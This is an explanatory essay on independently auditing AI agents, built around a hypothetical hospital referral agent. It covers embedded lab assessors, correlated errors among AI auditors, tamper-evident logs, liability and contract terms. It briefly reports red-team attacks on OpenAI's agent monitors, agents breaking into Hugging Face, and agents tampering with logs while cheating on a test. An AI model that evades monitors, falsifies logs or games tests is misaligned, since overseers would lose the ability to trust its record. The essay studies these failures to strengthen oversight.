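Critics object mainly to the limits on whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, but if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other.

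The Horizon case supports this objection. The notes that Fujitsu's engineers wrote for one another were among the best evidence that the system had faults, and the equivalent notes at an AI lab may well be on Slack. Reading all of the lab's Slack messages would expose a lot of unrelated private and commercial material, so a workable compromise might be to let assessors search only the channels where staff discuss incidents.

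The other objection is about scope. Nathan Calvin, another critic whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, called METR's assignment extremely narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Both Calvin and Mowshowitz welcomed the work as a first step. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. Goodfire may have technical independence, one of the three kinds in IEEE 1012, but an assessor whose main readers are the developer's researchers is closer to an expert colleague than to an auditor.

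OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they have a process for getting OpenAI's statements on what they learn informally. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI keeps this agreement, since a company can usually find a commercial reason to withhold a damaging document.

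The dispute intensified less than a month after Altman's promise, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason, although talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any company secrets, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported.

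OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers described in their public letter. The leaders gave no details and said they generally keep employment matters private.

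Nobody outside OpenAI can settle who is right, but the dispute still affects embedded assessment. Employees who saw a colleague lose a job after working with METR may hesitate to talk to Apollo, whatever the real reason was. The three researchers warned of this effect in their letter. A written rule protecting staff who answer an assessor's questions would reduce the fear without requiring OpenAI to discuss the dismissals.

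### What assessors have found so far

METR's earlier work suggests that outsiders given insiders' access can find flaws that a company's own staff have missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Both companies already had staff working on these systems.

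METR also contradicted a developer in public. In November it published a study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, based on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal evidence, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. A model owner that builds a client's system has the same opportunity to give a milder account in public than in private.

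Readers have to take much of the finding on trust, however. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's complaint that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, which would make the risks worse. He also said that the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The study therefore shows what METR can do with good access, but it did not test the newer terms.

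### Do the assessors reach the client's system?

None of these arrangements covers the referral agent. Apollo will examine training, tests and what models do when OpenAI's own staff use them. Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests of its models. METR's employees at Anthropic cannot see customer data, so they could not read the hospital's letters or find out what an agent had done with them. None of the assignments includes the deployment companies' projects.

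The companies' own descriptions of outside testing also focus on the model. In 2025 OpenAI described independent testing as work in which outside teams reach a claim or assessment about a particular capability of its most advanced models. The White House accord promises that its steps will give customers, as well as the companies and the public, "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But the controls that the outside auditor must examine concern hacking, biological and chemical threats, and whether models behave as intended during training and deployment. A model could pass all these checks while an agent built on it sent letters with blank test results to the routine queue.

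The reports could still help the hospital judge whether the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it, which is one of the claims a contractor renting the model could not sign. If Apollo finds that models do not subvert OpenAI's controls and that OpenAI could detect an attempt, the hospital has some reason to trust its own test results more. The hospital should first check that Apollo examined the model version used in the agent, and what OpenAI removed from the report. Apollo looks for deliberate subversion, which would not necessarily include an agent skipping some database searches on a busy day.

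A hospital that hires one of the deployment companies can use the best of these terms for its own assessor. The contract could give the assessor the agent's defect log, a record of every change to the agent and its model, and the right to question any engineer on the project, not only those on an approved list. The contractor could remove trade secrets from the report, but the assessor would decide its conclusions and list whatever the contractor withheld. The contractor would have to reveal far less than Anthropic has already agreed to reveal to METR, because the assessor would examine one agent and not the lab's unreleased models.

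### What the law requires of model owners

Three American states have passed laws for the companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to assurance because it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

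OpenAI and Anthropic have these duties as developers, whether or not they also build systems for clients. The duties concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. They are not meant for incidents such as a patient going blind because a letter sat in the wrong queue. The Illinois audits will not measure a triage agent's miss rate, but they may improve matters indirectly, since an auditor who returns every year can notice when a company's account of its models changes.

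Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks for independent outside evaluation of the most capable models, with some exceptions. The Act itself requires model providers to document a model's capabilities and limits for firms that build systems on it. A contractor that rents the model gets this documentation from another company and has good reason to read it critically. When the contractor and the model provider belong to the same group, the documentation may never leave the group, so the hospital should ask for its own copy before it signs.

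## What if the auditor's tools run on the model being audited?

Suppose the hospital hires an assessor who has no tie to the contractor or the model provider. The referral agent reads about 200,000 letters a year and, for each one, logs what it read, which tools it called and what it decided. Nobody can read all of those logs, so the assessor uses a language model to pick out decisions that look wrong. If that tool runs on the same model as the agent, it may misread "a curtain over one eye" just as the agent did and accept the letter as routine. The assessor would then honestly report that the check had found no missed letters.

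Evaluators already use language models to read logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by staff of the UK and US government AI institutes, METR and others, notes that reading every transcript in a large dataset is impractical. It explains how to build scanners, programs that search logs for a pattern, often by putting a question to a language model. In its worked example, a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed some refusals because models refuse in many different ways. Assessors want a language model because it can recognise a refusal without those keywords. The guide adds that such scanners work best when people oversee them and check their results.

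### A bias that a new conversation mostly removes

A model is especially unreliable when it judges something it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of an action, either in the conversation where the model had acted or in a new one. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of malicious instructions hidden in the files. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

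Telling a model that it had written something did not by itself produce the bias. An assessor can therefore avoid most of it by starting a new conversation for every letter and never asking the agent to grade its own work. But a new conversation does not change what the model learned in training, so a model that does not connect "a curtain over one eye" with a threat to sight will misread the phrase in any conversation.

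### Grading independence on three scales

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that assessors should treat independence as a matter of degree. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor's AI share with the audited system? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
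| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools, filters and hosting | The agent, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the model provider, who keep the logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Only the provider, by inventing a record before anyone seals it |
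| 3 | Somebody other than the audited party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No component that learned from data, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced it |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the audited model and relies on the agent's own account.

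The hospital's assessor could earn a 3 for control if the contract guarantees access. But a tool that runs on the agent's model gets a 0 for shared parts, and the contractor's ordinary logs get a 1 for evidence, so the audit gets the lowest of the three grades, 0. Moving the tool to another company's model and toolset would raise the overall grade to 1, and better logs would then raise it to 2. If the tool's vendor will not disclose which model it uses, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade for shared parts at 1. Many hospitals will need that rule, since a small firm that sells an "AI audit platform" probably rents its model too.

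### What a shared part costs

A common-cause failure happens when two checks fail together because they share a part. Reliability engineers have modelled such failures since the 1970s, and Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the engineers' method to AI auditors.

Suppose the hospital collects 1,000 oddly worded urgent letters. With probability g, a letter defeats every tool built on the agent's model. Otherwise each tool misses it with probability r, independently of the others. The miss rate of any one tool is then

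p = g + (1 − g)r,

and the chance that k tools on the same model all miss a letter is

g + (1 − g)rᵏ.

If g is 0.05 and r is 0.1, the agent misses 145 of the 1,000 letters. The model always misses 50 of these, and the other 95 are chance slips. An auditor's tool on the same model catches nine in ten of the slips but none of the 50, so about 60 letters remain unfound. More tools on that model would catch the remaining slips but still leave the 50. If the auditor instead uses an unrelated tool that also misses 14.5 per cent of the letters, but its misses are independent of the agent's, it catches most of the 50 as well, and only about 21 letters remain unfound.

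| Urgent letters that nobody catches (r = 0.1) | g = 5% | g = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| Agent and one same-model auditor | 5.95% | 1.99% |
| Agent and two same-model auditors | 5.10% | 1.10% |
| Agent and any number of same-model auditors | Never below 5% | Never below 1% |
| Agent and one unrelated auditor with the same miss rate | 2.10% | 1.19% |

In this model, one unrelated auditor always does better than one same-model auditor with the same miss rate. It does better than any number of same-model auditors only if p² < g, or equivalently g > (r/(1 − r))². When r is 0.1, the threshold for g is about 1.23 per cent, so one unrelated auditor does better than any number of same-model auditors in the left-hand column but worse than two in the right-hand column. If the tools are careless and r is 0.3, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent, because most misses are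 then slips that any second reading might catch.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that some letters defeat every copy of the agent's model every time. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that data on pairs of reviewers cannot establish this. Letters may instead vary in difficulty, so that a tenth reading sometimes succeeds where nine have failed. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point. In their comparison, the two assumptions give the same results for one reviewer and for two, but with nine reviewers 4.64 per cent of faults escape under the first assumption and 0.94 per cent under the second. The 5 per cent limit in the table is therefore the worst case, and only tests with three or more reviewers could show how close a real system comes to it. The unrelated auditor's 2.1 per cent is optimistic, since a badly written letter is hard for everyone.

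Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that a conventional internal audit of an agent finds and reports only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. This figure comes from assumed parameters, not from an audit, and is unrelated to the 5.95 per cent above. They assume that a second agent from the same model family shares 90 per cent of the first one's misses, which leaves it able to catch 9.9 per cent of them, and that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. Multiplying 9.9 by 0.6 gives 5.9. Other plausible assumptions give anything from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent.

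Under the same assumed numbers, using the lowest grade as the overall grade can rank audits in the wrong order. An internal team with a different model and well-protected evidence (grades 1, 3 and 3) finds more in the worst case than an audit with grades of 2 throughout, although its overall grade is lower. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that an audit report should always state all three grades, and the hospital should ask for them.

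### Is another company's model unrelated?

The obvious remedy is to run the auditor's tool on a model from a different company. How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' misses, which is 0 if they coincide only by chance and 1 if they always coincide. If the models miss faults at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example with g at 0.05, ρ is 0.31. The correlation also shows how many independent opinions a panel of n reviewers is worth:

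n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.31 are worth about 2.6, and no panel with that correlation can be worth more than 3.2.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent by voting. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per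 cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if their errors were independent. An assessor who treats a unanimous verdict as near-certain would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of error.

Judges from the same company were only slightly more alike than judges from different ones, and the most similar pair of judges was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The judges were comparing sentences, which is a different task from auditing, and people disagreed on many of the sentence pairs. On the pairs where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes.

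Newer models seem no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The three were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that the errors of more accurate models coincide more often on multiple-choice questions. This is awkward for assessors, who will want to use the best models in their tools.

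Combining strong and weak models gave more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and small ones with published weights. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.88 votes to 3.83. But the three leading models alone gave the best majority decisions on that test, since the small ones were right only about two-thirds of the time. For the hospital's assessor, a weaker model may be more useful for raising doubts than for voting. Any letter on which it disagrees with the agent could go to a specialist, though this would cause many false alarms.

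*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) reports a small experiment that resembles an audit more closely. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that one AI model had written. Two reviews by that model, each in a new session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different company's model found 56.7 per cent. Song could not establish that using different models caused the improvement, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, which may have been the stronger reviewer. A lightweight model from another company did no better than the original.

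The assessor can test for shared blind spots directly. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. The hospital's specialists could decide the correct answers for 200 difficult urgent letters, and the assessor could run both the agent and the audit tool on them. If each misses 20, they would share about two misses by chance. If they share 12, the assessor needs a different audit tool, regardless of which company made the current one.

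### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs.

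Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, we would expect about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and programs from both universities failed together. Several students had to check whether three points lie on a line and remembered only one of the two angles that show it. They made the same mistake without copying from each other because they found the same part of the problem difficult.

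Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It tested 48 programs written by agents in three programming languages, using models from several companies. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing the circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

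Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million, while the average group of three failed 131 times when its members voted. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. The worst group still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. Similarly, a second AI reviewer protects well against an unusual mistake by the first, but poorly against a mistake that most models make.

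### What human reviewers fix

A rheumatologist who reads a letter afresh shares no model, training data or filters with the agent, and Ghanem and Al-Bander give this kind of human review the highest grade on shared parts. But the benefit depends on which letters the rheumatologist reads. If an audit tool running on the agent's model flags 85 of the 145 missed letters and the rheumatologist reads only those, the other 60 will still be missed. The rheumatologist must also read a random sample of the letters the tool accepted, and should rank them before seeing the tool's output.

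Human reviewers can share blind spots too, such as when they apply the same incomplete urgency criteria as the agent. Kohli estimated that ten of the people who labelled the sentences were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That is better than the AI panel, but the comparison is rough because the same people's majority vote defined the right answers.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also want a named person to have the power to refuse to sign the audit opinion. That person would have a reason to ask how the tool works, but wouldn't find any missed letters without examining some of the letters.

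Ordinary code is another check that shares no model with the agent. A short program can list every letter whose laboratory result was blank and confirm that each one went to the nurse. But the program may still share the agent's connection to the laboratory system. If that connection loses a result, the data both receive will look as though nobody ordered the test. The assessor should therefore get the list of tests directly from the laboratory.

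### Evidence that nobody can quietly rewrite

All these checks depend on the logs being genuine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that agents trying to cheat on a test had tried to tamper with logs. According to METR's full report of the same name, three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR said that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI, the company being audited, thus held the evidence, as Fujitsu did with Horizon.

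A contractor can make its logs harder to change unnoticed at modest cost. When the agent handles a letter, a program signs the record and computes a fingerprint, a short code that would be different if anyone altered a single character. Every evening the contractor sends the hospital one combined fingerprint for the day's records. If someone later edits the record of a missed letter, the assessor can recompute the fingerprint and see that it no longer matches. This gives the evidence a grade of 2 only if the hospital keeps the fingerprints where the contractor cannot reach them.

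Fingerprints do not stop anyone from writing a false record in the first place. For a grade of 3, the agent must run on secure hardware that signs a statement of which code is running, so a record from any other program would lack a valid signature. If the model is rented, only its provider can arrange this for the model itself. Even then, the assessor learns which code ran but not whether it ranked the letters correctly.

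A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that kept fingerprints of public web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the tool had stopped at its size limit of about 8.4 million bytes. The fingerprints were correct, but they covered only the part the tool had read. The referral agent's log could have the same defect if the agent read only the first two pages of a four-page letter. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include whether the reading finished, which set of cases it came from, and any exclusions and the reasons for them. The assessor could then find every letter the agent did not finish reading and give those to a rheumatologist first.

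## Who is held responsible when an assured system fails?

Suppose the records are complete and genuine, and they show how the referral agent failed one patient. Her doctor wrote that she had headaches and "a curtain over one eye", and the model did not connect the phrase with a threat to her sight. The laboratory system timed out, so the agent did not receive a result that suggested an inflamed artery, and it had been prompted to treat missing results as normal. Her letter went into the routine queue. The nurse was supposed to read a sample of those letters but had stopped during a busy winter. Two months earlier, an assessor had certified the agent after a test in which the laboratory link worked throughout. By the time a consultant saw the patient, she had lost sight in one eye.

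### Four possible defendants

The patient will probably sue the hospital, because it accepted her referral and she may never have heard of the other three organisations. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that organisations with vulnerable people in their care are sometimes liable when a contractor does the work carelessly, and it gave hospital patients as an example. A court would still have to decide whether that principle covers sorting letters with software. The hospital itself also made a mistake when it let the nurse's sampling lapse. The patient must also prove that an urgent appointment would have saved her sight.

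She has no contract with the contractor, so she would have to show that its carelessness injured her. The instruction about blank results is good evidence of that. In the European Union her task is becoming easier, because a new product liability directive covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If the maker withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The maker cannot use a contract to escape this liability.

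The model provider has the best defence, because the contractor chose the model, tested it and decided how its answers would be used. The directive also covers defective components, but a court would have to decide how often a model may misread a letter before it counts as defective. The assessor's liability depends on who was entitled to rely on its report.

Whoever loses in court will try to recover the money from the others, and the contracts between them limit how much each can recover. Suppose the patient wins $3 million from the hospital. The contractor's liability is capped at $2 million and the assessor's at its fee of $100,000. The contractor pays the model provider five cents a letter, or $10,000 a year for 200,000 letters, and the provider's terms cap its liability at one year's fees. Even if every claim succeeds, the cost divides like this:

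| Party | Final share of a $3 million award |
|---|---|
| Hospital | $900,000 |
| Contractor | $1,990,000 |
| Assessor | $100,000 |
| Model provider | $10,000 |

If the same fault injures five patients, the awards total $15 million but the caps don't change, so the hospital's share rises to $12.9 million.

The model provider's tiny share is realistic, because the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 both limited the company's liability to about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both companies also offered to defend customers against copyright claims over the model's output, but that promise doesn't help a hospital whose patient has gone blind. A large contractor may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one that promises the hospital $2 million of cover is accepting nearly all of the model's risk.

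### Terms that make a safety claim binding

For *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities and held a workshop with 11 people from industry. They found that government bodies often understand the technology less well than its suppliers do, that suppliers have too little incentive to be open about their systems, and that the parties do not agree on who should carry out which checks.

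Powell and Oswald proposed that supplier and client fill in a shared document, the system card, with evidence that the system meets the client's requirements. The client would need staff who could judge the evidence, and contract clauses that oblige the supplier to provide it. Powell and Oswald noted that suppliers often have considerable bargaining power, which is a reason to ask for the clauses before choosing a supplier. They illustrated the method only with hypothetical cases and called for trials on real ones.

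In March 2025 a European network of public buyers published updated model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. There has been less progress on dividing responsibility. Davis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no mandate specifies how responsibilities, information and access should pass down the supply chain, so firms that build on a model are poorly equipped to examine the faults they inherit.

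Lawyers' advice to private buyers has become more specific. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) recommends that a customer read the supplier's safety test results and ask whether the tests match its own use, since a model tested as a consumer chatbot may be unsuitable for decisions about patients. It treats security certificates as a baseline that is generally not enough. A customer may be unable to inspect the supplier's subcontractors, including the model provider, so the contract should make the supplier responsible for everything those subcontractors do or fail to do.

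Six kinds of term matter most to the hospital.

| Term | What it means | What the hospital could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | A promise that a stated fact is true, with damages if it is false | The 1-in-200 claim, word for word, for the named version and clinic |
| Indemnity | A promise to cover someone else's losses of a stated kind | Patients' claims that arise from the agent's errors, with legal costs |
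| Liability cap | The most that a party will have to pay | A separate, higher cap for injury to patients, and no cap if the contractor hid a fault it knew about |
| Audit right | Permission to examine the other party's work | The defect log and any engineer on the project, for an assessor whom the hospital picks |
| Notice of change | A duty to give warning before altering the system | Sixty days' notice, with the old version in service until the assessor has compared the two |
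| Access to logs | A right to the record of what the agent did | A copy of every decision record, stored where the contractor cannot change it |

The warranty, the notice of changes and the logs make assurance binding. Without a warranty, the miss rate in the contractor's safety case is only a description, and the hospital may have no claim if it is wrong. Without notice of changes, the warranty may refer to a version retired months ago. Without the logs, the hospital cannot prove that the agent read the letter and ranked it as routine. The indemnity and the cap determine who pays, and the cap also affects whether hiding a defect is cheaper for the contractor than repairing it.

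In return, the hospital will have to accept responsibility for some settings. National Law Review advises the parties to write down which ones, because the division between the supplier's defaults and the customer's choices directly affects liability. If the hospital's managers can change the threshold for "urgent", the contractor will want the warranty to lapse when they do. That is fair if the log also records who changed the threshold.

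National Law Review also warns that AI suppliers often fail or change hands. Customers usually resist letting a supplier transfer a contract to another firm, but with AI suppliers it may be wise to allow transfers on defined conditions and to secure the right to take the data elsewhere. If a hospital's contractor goes bankrupt, the contractor cannot pay claims under its warranty.

Two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 set the main rules of this kind for US federal agencies. M-25-22, on buying AI, requires contracts to forbid suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. It also calls for terms that let agencies keep testing a system after purchase and require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features. M-25-21, on using AI, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, which include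 many medical decisions. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. A third memorandum, from December 2025, adds contract requirements about accuracy and political neutrality for language models.

Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment of its effects, but that person can work for the agency. So a federal hospital could buy the referral agent and comply without hiring an outside assessor, relying partly on results the contractor supplied.

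### Who is the "provider" in EU law?

If the hospital is in the European Union, the AI Act determines which party has to show that the agent is safe. The Act gives most duties to the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider is usually the contractor and need not be the company that trained the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the two developers and users, which suits ready-made software. But a hospital that commissions an agent and launches it under the hospital's own name may be the provider itself, because the definition includes having a system developed.

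The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, arrange the conformity assessment and correct faults. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents. The hospital in the example broke its duty to follow the instructions if they told the nurse to read a sample of unflagged letters and the nurse did not.

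A change to the system can turn someone else into the provider.

| What happens | Who is then the provider |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses the contractor's agent as instructed | The contractor |
| The hospital rebrands a high-risk agent that was already on sale | The hospital, though a contract can divide the duties differently |
| A second contractor substantially modifies the agent | The second contractor |
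| The hospital starts ranking letters by urgency with a general chatbot that was not high-risk before | The hospital |

After such a change, the original provider must still cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Firms that supply components for a high-risk system, including models, must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access that provider will get. The contractor can use this rule to demand more than a system card from a model provider, but the Act does not specify how much is enough.

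A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A contractor can therefore describe planned updates in advance and avoid a new assessment for each. For other updates the boundary is unclear, and Davis and colleagues report that it remains ambiguous when an integrator's changes trigger legal duties. For example, it would be hard to say whether adding one sentence about jaw pain to the prompt is a substantial modification.

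For most of the high-risk uses that the EU AI Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, the provider may assess its own system without an outside body. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, the provider may do this only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. For products that already need approval under other EU laws, those laws decide who does the assessment.

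The referral agent could fall on either side of this line. The Act's list includes systems for emergency triage of patients, which the builder may assess itself. But EU law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the July 2026 amendments did not remove medical devices from the Act's full high-risk rules. Which rules apply to the agent depends largely on the purpose that the contractor states for it. A contractor may try to avoid an outside assessment by calling the agent an administrative tool for sorting post, so the hospital should read that description as carefully as the test results.

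Neither route is compulsory under the Act yet. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. These dates will not move if the technical standards are late. The Omnibus also made the assessment procedure lighter for some mid-sized companies, and many contractors would qualify. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the limit as fewer than 750 employees, with either turnover of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million.

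Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards, though Legal 500 notes that systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. A contractor has a reason to launch early and to call every later change minor. The hospital's contract can require an outside assessment at any time, so the hospital does not have to wait for 2028.

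### Michigan's fraud system

American courts have had to decide whether a public body's contractors can be held responsible for a faulty system they helped design. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $52 million system that automatically accused people of fraud. If a claimant did not return a questionnaire, the software recorded fraud. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions. The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

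Several claimants sued agency staff and two of the firms behind the project. FAST Enterprises had built the system. CSG Government Solutions had advised the state, helped write the specification and managed the project. Both firms argued that the state had made the decisions. In 2021 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against either firm (*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, FindLaw).

CSG had not built the software and had no final say over it. But it had helped write the specification, which required the system to decide cases "without staff intervention", and had recommended spreading a claimant's earnings evenly over a period when real figures were missing. The judge reasoned that it is natural for a client to follow the recommendation of an expert adviser with a neutral role. The client's final decision therefore did not break the link between the advice and the harm. The agency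 had ignored CSG's recommendation to word the questionnaires more clearly, but that was not enough to end the claim.

The judge found FAST's argument about causation stronger, since the company may have had little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had promised in writing that its product would comply with federal and state law, and the judge counted the promise against it. The judge also rejected FAST's argument that it had followed the state's instructions in good faith, calling this a version of the "just following orders" defence, which American courts have not respected since the Second World War.

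By this reasoning, if the referral agent's contractor promises to comply with clinical guidelines, it cannot safely blame the hospital for asking it to treat blanks as unremarkable. An assessor that recommends going live is in a position similar to CSG's, because the hospital will naturally follow its advice.

The reasoning is a limited precedent. The judge decided only that the claimants had enough evidence for a trial. Their claim also rested on a constitutional right to fair procedure that binds the state and those who act for it, so a private hospital's patient would need another legal basis. In June 2023 an appeal court removed two agency supervisors from the suit because no earlier case had clearly established that the notices they sent were unlawful. The claims against the contractors were still pending at that point, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.

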